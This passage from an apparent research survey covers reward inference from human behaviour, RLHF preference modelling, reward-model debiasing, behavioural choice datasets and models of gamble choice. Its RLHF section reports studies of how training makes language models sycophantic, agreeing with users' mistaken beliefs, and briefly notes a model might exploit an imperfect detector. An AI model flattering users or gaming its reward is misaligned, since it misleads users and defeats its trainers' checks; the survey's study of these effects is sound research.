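A bias model can match behaviour perfectly in one setting and still cause large errors in the inferred values in another. Suppose a researcher has studied only rewards delayed by one step and found that people give them half the weight of immediate rewards. Exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 and hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 both fit this exactly. The researcher then sees someone give up 1 unit of reward now for a benefit ten steps away. The benefit must be worth at least 11 units to this person when it arrives if they discount hyperbolically, but at least 1,024 if they discount exponentially. The researcher cannot tell from the one-step data which figure is right.

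In the bound from Hong and colleagues, D is an average over the states the person visits, so the model's errors about situations that never arise don't increase it. However, the visited states are those in the behaviour from which the observer infers the reward, and they may differ from the states in the data used to fit the model. D also depends on the person's true reward function, so if a researcher fits the bias model to people pursuing one goal, the bound is useful for someone with another goal only if the bias stays the same.

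An inferred reward function can also fail when an assistant uses it in a new environment. Hong and colleagues offer no bound on its performance there, because small differences between reward functions can cause large losses in some environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a perfect bias model doesn't prevent this. An observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right ranking of policies for the environment where the behaviour took place. If the effects of actions or the discount factor then change, the inferred function may rank policies in nearly the opposite order from the true one. The ranking is certain to stay correct only if nothing but the starting point changes. Their other work showed that, for hyperbolic discounters, the inferred function can be wrong even in the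 original environment.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) extends the warning to learned reward functions in general, concluding that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Hong and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep improving models of people. Skalse and Abate doubt that better models alone will be enough, since even a very good one will contain small errors. They recommend examining an inferred reward function before using it and combining behaviour with other evidence about what people want. They also suggest that the assistant plan cautiously, in case its inferred reward function is wrong.

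## Bias models for people who compare AI answers

The most common use of reward inference today is training language models. Developers show people a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from the choices. They then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually model how people err in these comparisons with one short formula.

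### From comparisons to a reward

The *Bradley–Terry formula* gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and β is the rationality coefficient, so this is Boltzmann rationality with two options. The *reward model* that calculates r is a language model altered to output a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log σ(β [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) over all comparisons.

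Suppose a developer knows that two answers, A and B, differ by 2 units of reward, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. A rater picks A. If β is 1, raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, so the developer should now be 88% confident that A is better. If β is 0.25, the developer should be only 62% confident, and would need four judgements, all for A, to reach 88%.

However, lowering β for every judgement mostly changes the scale of the rewards and does not make a reward model more cautious. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, the formula fits when β times the gap is 1.1, so the inferred gap is 1.1 if β is 1 and 4.4 if β is 0.25. A developer who wants to discount some judgements has to give them a lower β than the others.

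### How a taste becomes a reward

The reward model learns which answer won but not why. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. If longer, more confident or more agreeable answers win more often, a reward model that scores them higher predicts raters' choices better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) makes the same point about surface cues in a public preference dataset, where the cues do predict which answer won.

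Further training can turn raters' slight preference into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. With β = 1, the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.41 higher. Idealised RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(strength × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At a strength of 5, a model that agreed with the mistake 30% of the time before this training will agree 76% of the time afterwards.

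Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Under weak optimisation, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such answers. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic, if they overwhelmingly prefer the correction in a few. To test real reward models, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

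They propose penalising answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong, and prove that this penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They did not train a model with it. The penalty also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and training against an imperfect one may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

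*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested whether a system should estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback. For example, someone may find it easy to say which of two routes is better but hard to demonstrate a good route with an awkward controller. The researchers first gave a person a known goal, collected feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most likely. They then used that β to infer unknown goals.

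In simulated grid worlds, simulated people gave feedback through demonstrations, comparisons, or stopping a robot partway along its route. When they followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 if the people were very noisy. Fitting β also helped with demonstrations from people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment, although a model of the actual bias often did much better still. For severely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann formula matched the behaviour well and the fitted β hardly changed from one goal to another, but many reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so a close fit did not guarantee that the right one could be identified.

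Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the example of the two answers, if the rater picks the worse one by mistake, a developer who assumes β = 0.25 still gives the correct reward function a probability of 38%. This falls to 12% at β = 1 and to 0.03% at β = 4, where a single mistake nearly rules out the correct reward function.

The study with people had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. For each goal, the researchers fitted β to feedback about the other four. This is a value test on new goals, though with the same people and kind of task. The fitted β improved the inferences from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons because the participants answered them almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which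 kind of feedback to request. Judging long answers from a language model is harder than comparing routes on a grid, so the result for comparisons may not carry over to that task.

### Discounting judgements that look biased

Horter and colleagues vary β from one judgement to the next. A second language model reads the prompt and the two answers and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality coefficient for that judgement is then

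β = σ(k (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for their larger dataset, θ = 0.4 and k = 30, a judgement with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

For a single pair of answers, this amounts to a weighted vote, because the fitted reward is higher for the answer whose supporters have the larger total β. Suppose a bias leads three raters to prefer the worse answer, while a fourth prefers the better one. With equal weights, the worse answer's fitted reward is higher by 1.1. If β is 0.05 for the three and 0.95 for the fourth, the better answer's fitted reward is higher by about 2.6. However, the method can only discount a biased judgement, not treat it as evidence for the other answer, so it fails if the same bias misleads every rater.

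The researchers used two collections of questions that psychologists or computer scientists had written to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and sunk costs. CogBias has about 30,000 cases, and the researchers used the ones covering 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one. They generated the labels themselves instead of asking people to rate the pairs, usually with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. The table shows how often a small open model, Mistral-7B, gave the sound answer to held-out CogBias questions after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

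| Biased labels for each sound label | Fixed β | β set for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three in four labels were biased, training with a fixed β produced a model that almost never gave the sound answer. Fixed values from 0.1 to 1 did about equally badly, as expected if a shared β only rescales the rewards. On BRU, the method reached 49%, versus 9% to 10% for the fixed values, but the test set had only 21 questions and its improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

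The results depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where the detector's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. On CogBias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the detector was systematically wrong and reverse its outputs. This version of the method therefore can't correct a bias until someone has named it and labelled some examples.

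In a test on 100 anchoring questions from a different source, CogBias, a model trained on BRU gave the sound answer to 44.3%, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Anchoring was already among the biases in its training data, so this shows some transfer to new questions but doesn't test transfer to new biases. The detector has also not been tested on biased judgements by real raters.

### Removing the cue from the reward model's input

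Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, restrict the reward model's input rather than changing the judgements. They assume that hidden factors generate each answer, some related to an irrelevant cue and some not. A neural network learns to separate the two groups, and the reward model receives only the factors unrelated to the cue.

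Their first theorem applies when the developer can measure the cue, such as the length of an answer. If changes in the cue affect the factors related to it strongly enough, the method can recover the factors unrelated to it without losing information or mixing in the cue. The guarantee depends on a strict definition of "spurious" that includes every factor statistically related to the cue. If longer answers also tend to be more thorough, the method would discard thoroughness along with length.

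The second theorem requires several raters with different biases, but the cue doesn't have to be measured. It recovers the factors that all the raters use. These are the right factors only if every rater responds to everything that matters and no irrelevant cue influences them all. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a cue that sways every rater would look the same as a real value, which is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

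The experiments with text tested only the first case. In one, Ng and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into the training answers so that it usually accompanied the preferred one, then weakened or reversed this pattern in the test data. The method's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another experiment, the training data linked positive shoe reviews with colour and negative ones with size. The method's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with the ordinary model's 31%. Both experiments tested the method out of distribution, but they changed only how strongly a known cue predicted the preferred answer. Ng and colleagues inserted or selected the cues, and they did not test new raters or a bias that the method had not been told about.

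### Other accounts of how people compare

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be wrong about what raters compare. When people judge clips of behaviour, developers usually assume that they add up the reward in each clip. Suppose a driver earns 50 for reaching a destination and 1 for each coin, and every move costs 1. One clip shows a detour to collect a coin, and another of the same length shows the driver heading straight for the destination without yet arriving. The detour has earned more so far, but many people would prefer the direct route. *Regret* captures this judgement by adding up how far each move falls short of the best one available:

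regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V* and Q* are the values of a state and of an action if the driver does as well as possible from then on.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make raters' choices fit the regret formula more closely. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. Participants who saw each clip's regret on screen followed the formula more closely, and the rewards inferred from their choices led to near-optimal driving more often. Training people to work out regret for themselves also helped. But when trained participants moved to a new game with different rewards, their choices fitted the formula no better than those of untrained participants, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. Training people to add up rewards,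 which is easier, did carry over, although in the original game it had led to comparatively poor inferred rewards. Unlike the corrections for language models described above, this one was tested on real raters in a new setting. However, in most RLHF for language models, raters compare single answers, and for these the regret and summed-reward accounts largely coincide.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents RePO, a method that scores each step in a long piece of reasoning partly by how the rest of the answer is likely to go. RePO trains the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. On one benchmark of general instructions, a small model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6%, compared with 23.9% for DPO, the standard method of this kind, and 34.7% for KTO,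 which is based on prospect theory. KTO beat RePO on another benchmark and, with a larger model, on two sets of mathematics problems from outside the training distribution. The preferences were synthetic or based on whether an answer was correct, and language models judged the general answers, so the results concern a training method more than how people compare answers.

The same is true of *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025). KTO already weights losses more than gains. *Humanline* adds the probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman measured with gambles, on the assumption that people misjudge what a language model is likely to write as they misjudge the odds of a gamble. In practice, it limits how much any one word can influence training and regularly updates the model used for comparison. With these changes, training on ready-made answers worked as well as training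 on fresh ones, which had previously given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Most of the gain came from the updates, which have little to do with misjudged probabilities. Liu and colleagues accept that they have not shown the distortions apply to text, and here too a language model judged the answers.

Another proposal is to record how long raters take to choose. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches a threshold. A fast choice therefore suggests a large difference, although careless raters also choose quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula if the times are ignored, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the times to estimate how strong each preference is.

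Response times may also help when raters disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater their own reward function, because a single function fitted to everyone gives a misleading average even with unlimited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of three or more answers can reveal what different groups of raters want, but comparisons of two cannot.

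### When raters would defend their choice

A rater who prefers a longer or more supportive answer might still prefer it after learning what had swayed them. In that case, a developer who discounts the judgement overrules the rater's values. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

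This is convincing where a question has a right answer. In one experiment, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. It is less convincing for matters of taste. Horter and colleagues list extra sensitivity to losses among the biases that may distort raters' choices. Liu and colleagues instead treat it as part of what makes an answer valuable to people, and no record of comparisons could show which view is right.

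Shapira and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting agreement as a fault only when the user's belief is false. Raters can therefore still prefer encouragement about a poem. The definition still overrides the preference of a rater who knowingly chooses a comforting falsehood, but the person who acts on the answer may need the truth more than the rater does.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead propose improving how developers ask the question, so that they have less to reinterpret afterwards. They also cite evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system. They therefore see comparisons as closer to survey answers than to observations of a stable preference, and in some cases there may be no settled preference for a correction to recover. Researchers could test this by showing raters what seems to have influenced them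 and asking whether they stand by their choice. Horter and colleagues could not run this test because they had generated the labels themselves.

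## Behavioural datasets used for fitting

Researchers tested many of the methods described so far on simulated people, choosing the biases themselves. To learn how real people err, they need records of real choices. Most of the large public collections come from psychology and economics experiments.

Two of these collections come from competitions to predict how people choose between gambles. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and Plonsky) describes the 2015 competition, CPC15, and *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, CPC18. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduces choices13k, which comes from a similar online experiment with many more problems. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine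 Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports people's choices in matrix games, in which two players each pick one of two options and a grid shows what each player earns from every combination. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues) introduces Psych-101, compiled from 160 psychology experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cross-Psych-101, which follows the same people through several tasks.

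| Dataset | Who took part | Choices | Pay | Feedback | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | 446 people, mostly students at two Israeli universities | About 330,000, on 150 pairs of gambles | Show-up fee plus the outcome of one random choice, around $12 in total | None for the first 5 of 25 rounds on each problem, then the outcomes of both options | Individual choices |
| CPC18 (includes CPC15) | 926 people, mostly Israeli undergraduates | 694,500, on 270 pairs of gambles | As in CPC15 | As in CPC15 | Individual choices |
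| choices13k | Online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 16 per problem | 242,879, on 13,006 pairs of gambles | $0.75 plus 10% of one random outcome | On 16 of each person's 20 problems | Averages for each problem |
| Matrix games | 4,673 US residents on the recruitment site Prolific | 93,460, in 2,416 games | $2 plus up to $0.50 from one random game | None until the end | Individual choices, which the researchers averaged for each game |
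| Psych-101 | 60,092 people in 160 experiments | 10,681,650 | Varies | Varies | Individual choices in order |
| Cross-Psych-101 | 591 US residents on Prolific | 261,551, in 12 tasks | £5 plus a performance bonus | In some tasks | Individual choices, linked across tasks |

Psych-101 includes both CPC18 and choices13k, so neither is a new setting for a model fitted to all of Psych-101.

### What gambles can teach

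Erev and colleagues first picked 30 problems to reproduce 14 well-known departures from standard theories of choice. All 14 appeared, though usually more weakly than in the original studies. They then generated 60 more problems at random. Where the probabilities were stated and one option paid more on average, people chose that option 64% of the time before getting any feedback. Choices differed clearly from an even split in 26 of these problems, and in 24 of the 26 most choices went to the better option. A model fitted only to problems picked to show departures from standard theories would therefore exaggerate how often people choose badly.

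The same experiments show that feedback can change a bias. When people could have 3 shekels for certain or an 80% chance of 4, they took the gamble 42% of the time before feedback and 60% of the time afterwards. Feedback helped here, because the gamble was worth 3.2 shekels on average. In another problem, people chose between 29 for certain and a gamble that paid at least 31 four times in five but only 6 otherwise. The gamble was worth only 27.6 on average, yet people chose it more often after feedback. In both problems, people moved towards the option that usually paid more, even when its average payoff was lower. A model fitted to the first five rounds describes choices made from the stated odds alone, so it may poorly predict the choices of someone who faces the same decision every day and sees the results.

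With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between more problems and more people per problem. Bourgin and colleagues show why the number of problems matters by scoring a leading theory of choice on repeated random samples from choices13k. The theory's error varied widely between samples of 210 problems, the size of CPC18's training set, but was much more stable with about 6,500 problems.

Each problem in choices13k has only about 16 participants, compared with about 100 in CPC18. If half of all people would always take a given gamble and the rest never would, the share who take it in a random group of 16 would typically differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points, versus about 5 in a group of 100.

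Averages also don't show how firmly people hold their preferences. If a gamble gets 50% of the choices, half the people may firmly want it, or everyone may be guessing. An assistant inferring their values should treat these cases differently. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of the choices13k problems. They also collected choices from new participants on a second set of 1,000 problems and checked their models against individual choices.

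### Why known payoffs are useful

Money gambles are attractive for alignment research because the experimenter sets the payoffs and probabilities, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each choice costs a person on average. If people want only the money, that cost measures their error, and the gambles can be used in methods that learn the planner from tasks with known rewards.

The assumption that people want the money is safest when one option is better regardless of their attitude to risk. When Erev and colleagues offered a choice between a certain 2 shekels and a certain 3, 97% of choices made before feedback were for the 3. (Thomas and colleagues studied the noisier online choices in choices13k.) In most problems the assumption is less safe, because someone who turns down a gamble may dislike risk.

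Real payment makes the assumption more plausible. Erev and colleagues planned to include imaginary payoffs too, but dropped them after a pilot study in which more than 30% of participants said they would rather take a 10% chance of losing 1,000, and otherwise win 1, than have nothing happen. The researchers also paid for only one randomly chosen round, so that people could not take a risk in one round and make up for it in another.

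The details of payment can undermine the calculation. In CPC15, losses came out of the show-up fee. In choices13k, according to the instructions, a negative outcome would set the bonus to zero. Suppose the options are 13 for certain, or a 60% chance of winning 50 and a 40% chance of losing 45. As described, the sure option is better on average, by 13 to 12. But if the bonus is 10% of the outcome and can't go below zero, the gamble adds 3 to the bonus on average and the sure option only 1.3. Someone who takes the gamble may just be earning as much as they can, even though they appear to be making a mistake or seeking risk.

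The payoffs in CPC15 are known, but they are not the whole reward function, because participants may also have wanted to save effort. Each participant made 750 choices, only one of which counted towards their pay. Choosing an option worth 3 shekels less than the alternative therefore reduced expected pay by 0.004 shekels, or about a tenth of a US cent. A participant who wanted the money but also wanted to finish quickly could reasonably have answered without much thought.

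Matrix games add another person, which makes errors harder to define. The best option depends on what the opponent will do, so a poor result may come from a wrong belief about the opponent rather than a failure to act on it. Each game in the dataset was played from both sides, so researchers can work out which option would have earned more against the participants. But players also see what their opponent stands to earn, and some may give up money to be fair. In a follow-up with 1,008 people and 500 new games, Zhu and colleagues also asked players how certain they were that they had made their best choice. Low certainty is some evidence of a mistake, which the choices alone cannot provide.

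### The same people in different tasks

Psych-101 is much broader. Its experiments cover memory, category learning, choosing between slot machines and planning over a few steps, and Binz and colleagues rewrote them all as text in a common format. This range includes tasks with no payoff, which are less useful for studying mistakes. In one, people see the names of three objects and pick the odd one out. Their answers show how they group things, but there is no reward to compare the answers with.

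As Asano and colleagues point out, Psych-101 also doesn't link the same person's choices across tasks. This matters for value inference because a method that learns someone's planner from paid gambles, then uses it to interpret their other choices, assumes that the planner stays the same. To check this assumption, a researcher has to observe the same person in both settings.

Even among gambles, there is some reason to doubt that biases generalise. In CPC15, the tendency to overweight rare events had a correlation of 0.0008 with the Allais paradox pattern, although researchers often explain both by the same distortion of probabilities. Loss aversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with risk aversion in another problem. These correlations may understate the real connections because each tendency was measured with only a few problems.

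Cross-Psych-101 has three tasks in each of four categories. The bandit tasks involve learning from repeated rewards, and the tradeoff tasks involve risk or delay. The structure tasks ask people to sort things or estimate quantities, while the social tasks concern fairness and cooperation. Each participant did the tasks in two categories. About 100 people did each of the six possible pairs, which is a small sample for learning how, say, a person's patience relates to their generosity.

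### Everyday behaviour

A discussion on an effective altruism forum, *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, lists many sources outside the laboratory, including eBay auctions, online poker, chess, elections and the films people choose to watch. Records of driving are another source. The people in such data pursue their own goals, often with much more at stake than a few dollars.

Behaviour in everyday activities is hard to interpret because no experimenter has set the reward. A driver who leaves a small gap, for example, may be inattentive or in a hurry. Chess is easier to interpret because players normally want to win and a computer can evaluate their moves, but few other everyday activities have such a clear goal.

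*Risky decision and happiness task* (2021) contains about 2.7 million choices by 47,067 adults who played a gambling game on a smartphone app. The game specifies the payoffs, but the players were unpaid volunteers, so it is less certain that they wanted to maximise their winnings. Some may have taken risks for fun.

### Data made from theories

Human choices are expensive to collect, so some researchers add synthetic ones. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new problems like those in CPC15 and 85,000 like those in CPC18. They then predicted how often people would choose each gamble using BEAST, a psychological theory that Erev and colleagues had developed for the 2015 competition. In BEAST, people judge a gamble by its average payoff and by particular outcomes they imagine, sometimes in a biased way, such as by assuming the worst. Bourgin and colleagues first trained a neural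 network on these predictions and then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of human choices.

The artificial answers contain no new evidence about people. Training on them gives the network a better starting point than random guesses, but it also teaches the network the theory's mistakes, which only human data can correct. If the human data cover a narrow range of problems, the network may keep those mistakes on other problems.

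Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, create artificial respondents because records of individual participants in social science experiments are rarely public. The artificial respondents' answers match the published averages, spreads and treatment effects. But many different populations could match the same statistics, so these records can't show which answers go together in a real person, as a model of individual biases requires.

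### What the datasets leave out

These datasets contain almost no long-term plans. In one task in Psych-101, people choose a spaceship, then choose an alien on the planet where they land, and immediately find out whether they won treasure. Other tasks ask people to choose between money now and more money later. None of these tasks requires anyone to carry out a plan over several months, so the data could not show how often people join a gym and stop going, or start a paper too late.

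Moral choices are more common, but they are hard to use for measuring mistakes. NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* lists moral dilemmas among the subjects of Psych-101, and in the social tasks in Cross-Psych-101, people divide money or contribute to a common fund. A dilemma has no agreed payoff, so more answers would help a model predict what people say but would not show which answers they would regret.

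The stakes are also low. The largest payment in the CPC18 experiments was 183 shekels, about $50, and the bonus in the matrix games could not exceed 50 cents. These datasets can't show whether people would think harder about a mortgage or an operation, or choose worse out of fear.

Most participants in the gamble and game experiments were Israeli students or online workers, and the matrix games and Cross-Psych-101 accepted only US residents. Newer collections are more varied. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It adds cross-cultural studies and studies of how behaviour changes with age, and records details such as participants' ages and nationalities. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) presents SocSci210,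 which has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in nationally representative studies, but many of those responses answer survey questions, which have no payoff against which to measure an error. *BehaviorBench* (2026) draws on economic games played by tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. These games come closer to combining a varied population with known payoffs, although, as in the matrix games, a player who gives up money may be acting on a value rather than making an error.

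## Predictive models of choices between gambles

When an experimenter sets the payoffs, learning how people choose becomes an ordinary prediction problem. The inputs are the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles, and the output is the share of people who pick each one. The classic theories of choice are formulas for this share with a few numbers left open:

V(A) = Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ)

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [V(A) − V(B)]))

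Gamble A pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The function u turns money into utility, and w turns probabilities into decision weights. The second line is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Expected utility theory sets w(p) = p, so only u has to be estimated. Prospect theory also allows w to be nonlinear and a loss to count for more than an equal gain. Researchers fit either theory by searching for the parameters that minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and observed choice shares.

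Prospect theory's fitted parameters can change a lot from one set of choices to another. Plonsky and colleagues fitted the theory to 182 problems from CPC18, using only choices made before feedback. With their parameters, a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $5, so the person in the earlier example would keep the $10. With the curve fitted to Tversky and Kahneman's graduate students, the same gamble is worth $13. A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $42 under both fits.

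Part of the difficulty is that u and w act together, as in the $45 choice. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) deals with this in experiments where people name the sure sum they would accept instead of a gamble. Its method assumes a form for u, works out the weight each answer implies, fits w to those weights and then readjusts u.

### Learning the curves and dropping the constraints

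Peterson and colleagues replaced the formula for u with a small neural network that could learn any smooth curve, trained it on about 9,000 problems from choices13k, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The learned curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed, with each extra dollar mattering less and losses treated differently from gains. Even when trained on only a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than any of the theorists' curves. It correctly predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of the held-out problems. Learning w as well raised this to 82.3%. The learned w overweighted small probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems.

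They then removed one constraint at a time.

| Model class | What the prediction depends on | What it newly permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) for each gamble | An extra dollar can matter less to someone who wins more |
| Prospect theory | Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ) for each gamble | People can misjudge or reweight probabilities |
| Value-based | Any function of one gamble's payoffs and probabilities, calculated separately for each gamble | A payoff can count differently depending on what else the same gamble might pay |
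| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles together | A gamble's appeal can depend on the alternative |

Moving from prospect theory to the value-based class reduced the error more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. But a value-based model still gives every gamble a single number, so it cannot represent someone who tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The context-dependent network, which can represent such cycles, brought the largest improvement of all and correctly predicted which gamble was more popular 84.8% of the time.

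Cumulative prospect theory, the most widely used modern version, adds a constraint. With the earlier weighting curve (γ = 0.61) and linear utility, the original formula values a 10% chance of $100 at about $19. It values a slightly worse gamble, with a 5% chance of $100 and another 5% chance of $99, at about $26, because it inflates two small probabilities instead of one. The cumulative version prevents this by weighting the chance of winning at least a given amount. This constraint improved predictions with as little data as earlier experiments had, but made them slightly worse with the full dataset.

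The percentages understate the progress because a prediction counts as correct whenever it identifies the more popular gamble, even if it puts that gamble's share at 55% when the true share is 90%. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) uses the same cross-validation procedure and reports mean squared errors of 0.0222 for the learned utility curve and 0.0114 for the best model in its comparison, which correspond to typical errors of about 15 and 11 percentage points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because each observed share comes from only about 16 people.

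### A mixture of simple theories

The context-dependent network predicts choices well but explains little about how people make them. To find out which parts of the context mattered, Peterson and colleagues returned to the form Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ) and let u and w depend on selected information. Letting u depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only marginally. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them a great deal, and adding the probabilities made little further difference.

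The network did much better than the older theories on some problems, especially those where every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other, and those where the choice was between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

This led to their *mixture of theories*, a model with two utility functions and two weighting functions. For each problem, one neural network takes both gambles as input and sets the blend of utility functions, and another sets the blend of weighting functions. After training, one utility function treated gains and losses symmetrically, while the other gave losses extra weight. One weighting function left probabilities unchanged, and the other inflated small ones. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model skips the calculation and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it anyway. The mixture correctly predicted the more popular gamble 84.2% of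 the time, close to the unconstrained network's accuracy, and needed less data.

Seror's model is nearly as accurate as the mixture of theories but has no utility function. It contains twelve simple rules, such as comparing the most likely outcomes or avoiding the gamble with the worst extreme outcome. Each rule selects one of the gambles or makes no selection. The predicted share of choices for a gamble is the total weight of the rules that select it, divided by the total weight of all rules that make a selection. The weights vary with features of the problem, so the model allows people to rely on different rules in different problems. Its mean squared error is 0.0117, about 97% of the way from the error of the learned utility curve to that of the mixture of theories.

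About half of the weight goes to two rules that represent inattention, which is consistent with the suspicion that some online participants guessed. Seror also checked how well each model could fit data with the real pattern scrambled. The mixture of theories fit a substantial amount of this meaningless variation, while the rule model fit almost none, so a good fit is more informative when it comes from the rule model.

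### How BEAST predicts a choice

BEAST, the most successful psychological theory in the prediction competitions, does not bend money or probabilities either. The name is short for "best estimate and sampling tools", the two parts of its formula. A simulated person chooses gamble A if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of the average payoff, ST is the average of the imagined outcomes, and e is random noise, which shrinks when the choice is easy. The simulated person imagines outcomes in one of four ways:

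- drawing them with their true probabilities, which favours the option that usually pays more
- treating every possible outcome as equally likely
- attending only to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss
- leaning towards the worst outcome.

Suppose someone chooses between 3 shekels for certain and an 80% chance of 4, imagines one outcome of the gamble, and there is no noise. The gamble's average payoff is 0.2 higher than the sure sum. If they imagine winning 4, that adds 1 to the gamble's advantage and they take it. If they imagine winning nothing, that subtracts 3 and they take the sure sum. Someone who draws outcomes with their true probabilities therefore takes the gamble 80% of the time, someone who treats the outcomes as equally likely takes it half the time, and someone who imagines the worst outcome never takes it.

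As Thomas and colleagues describe, the original model simulates 4,000 such people, who differ in six properties, including how noisy they are, how many outcomes they imagine and how often they use each method. The predicted share is the proportion of them who choose the gamble. The researchers fit only the upper limit of each property's range. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky rewrite BEAST as a differentiable function, so that a computer can learn its parameters from larger datasets by gradient descent, as it would a neural network's.

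### The 2018 competition

The organisers of CPC18 gave competitors data on 210 problems and asked them to predict average choices in 60 new problems, for each of five blocks of five rounds. Competitors had to submit working code before they saw the new problems, so nobody could tune a model to the answers. Forty-six teams registered and twenty submitted a model by the deadline.

The organisers reported accuracy as an *equivalent number of observations* (ENO), the number of people a researcher would have to observe for their average behaviour to predict the next person's as accurately as the model does. Suppose half of all people always take a particular gamble and the rest never do. The share who take it in a random group of 25 will typically differ from half by 10 percentage points, so a model whose prediction is typically off by 10 points has an ENO of 25.

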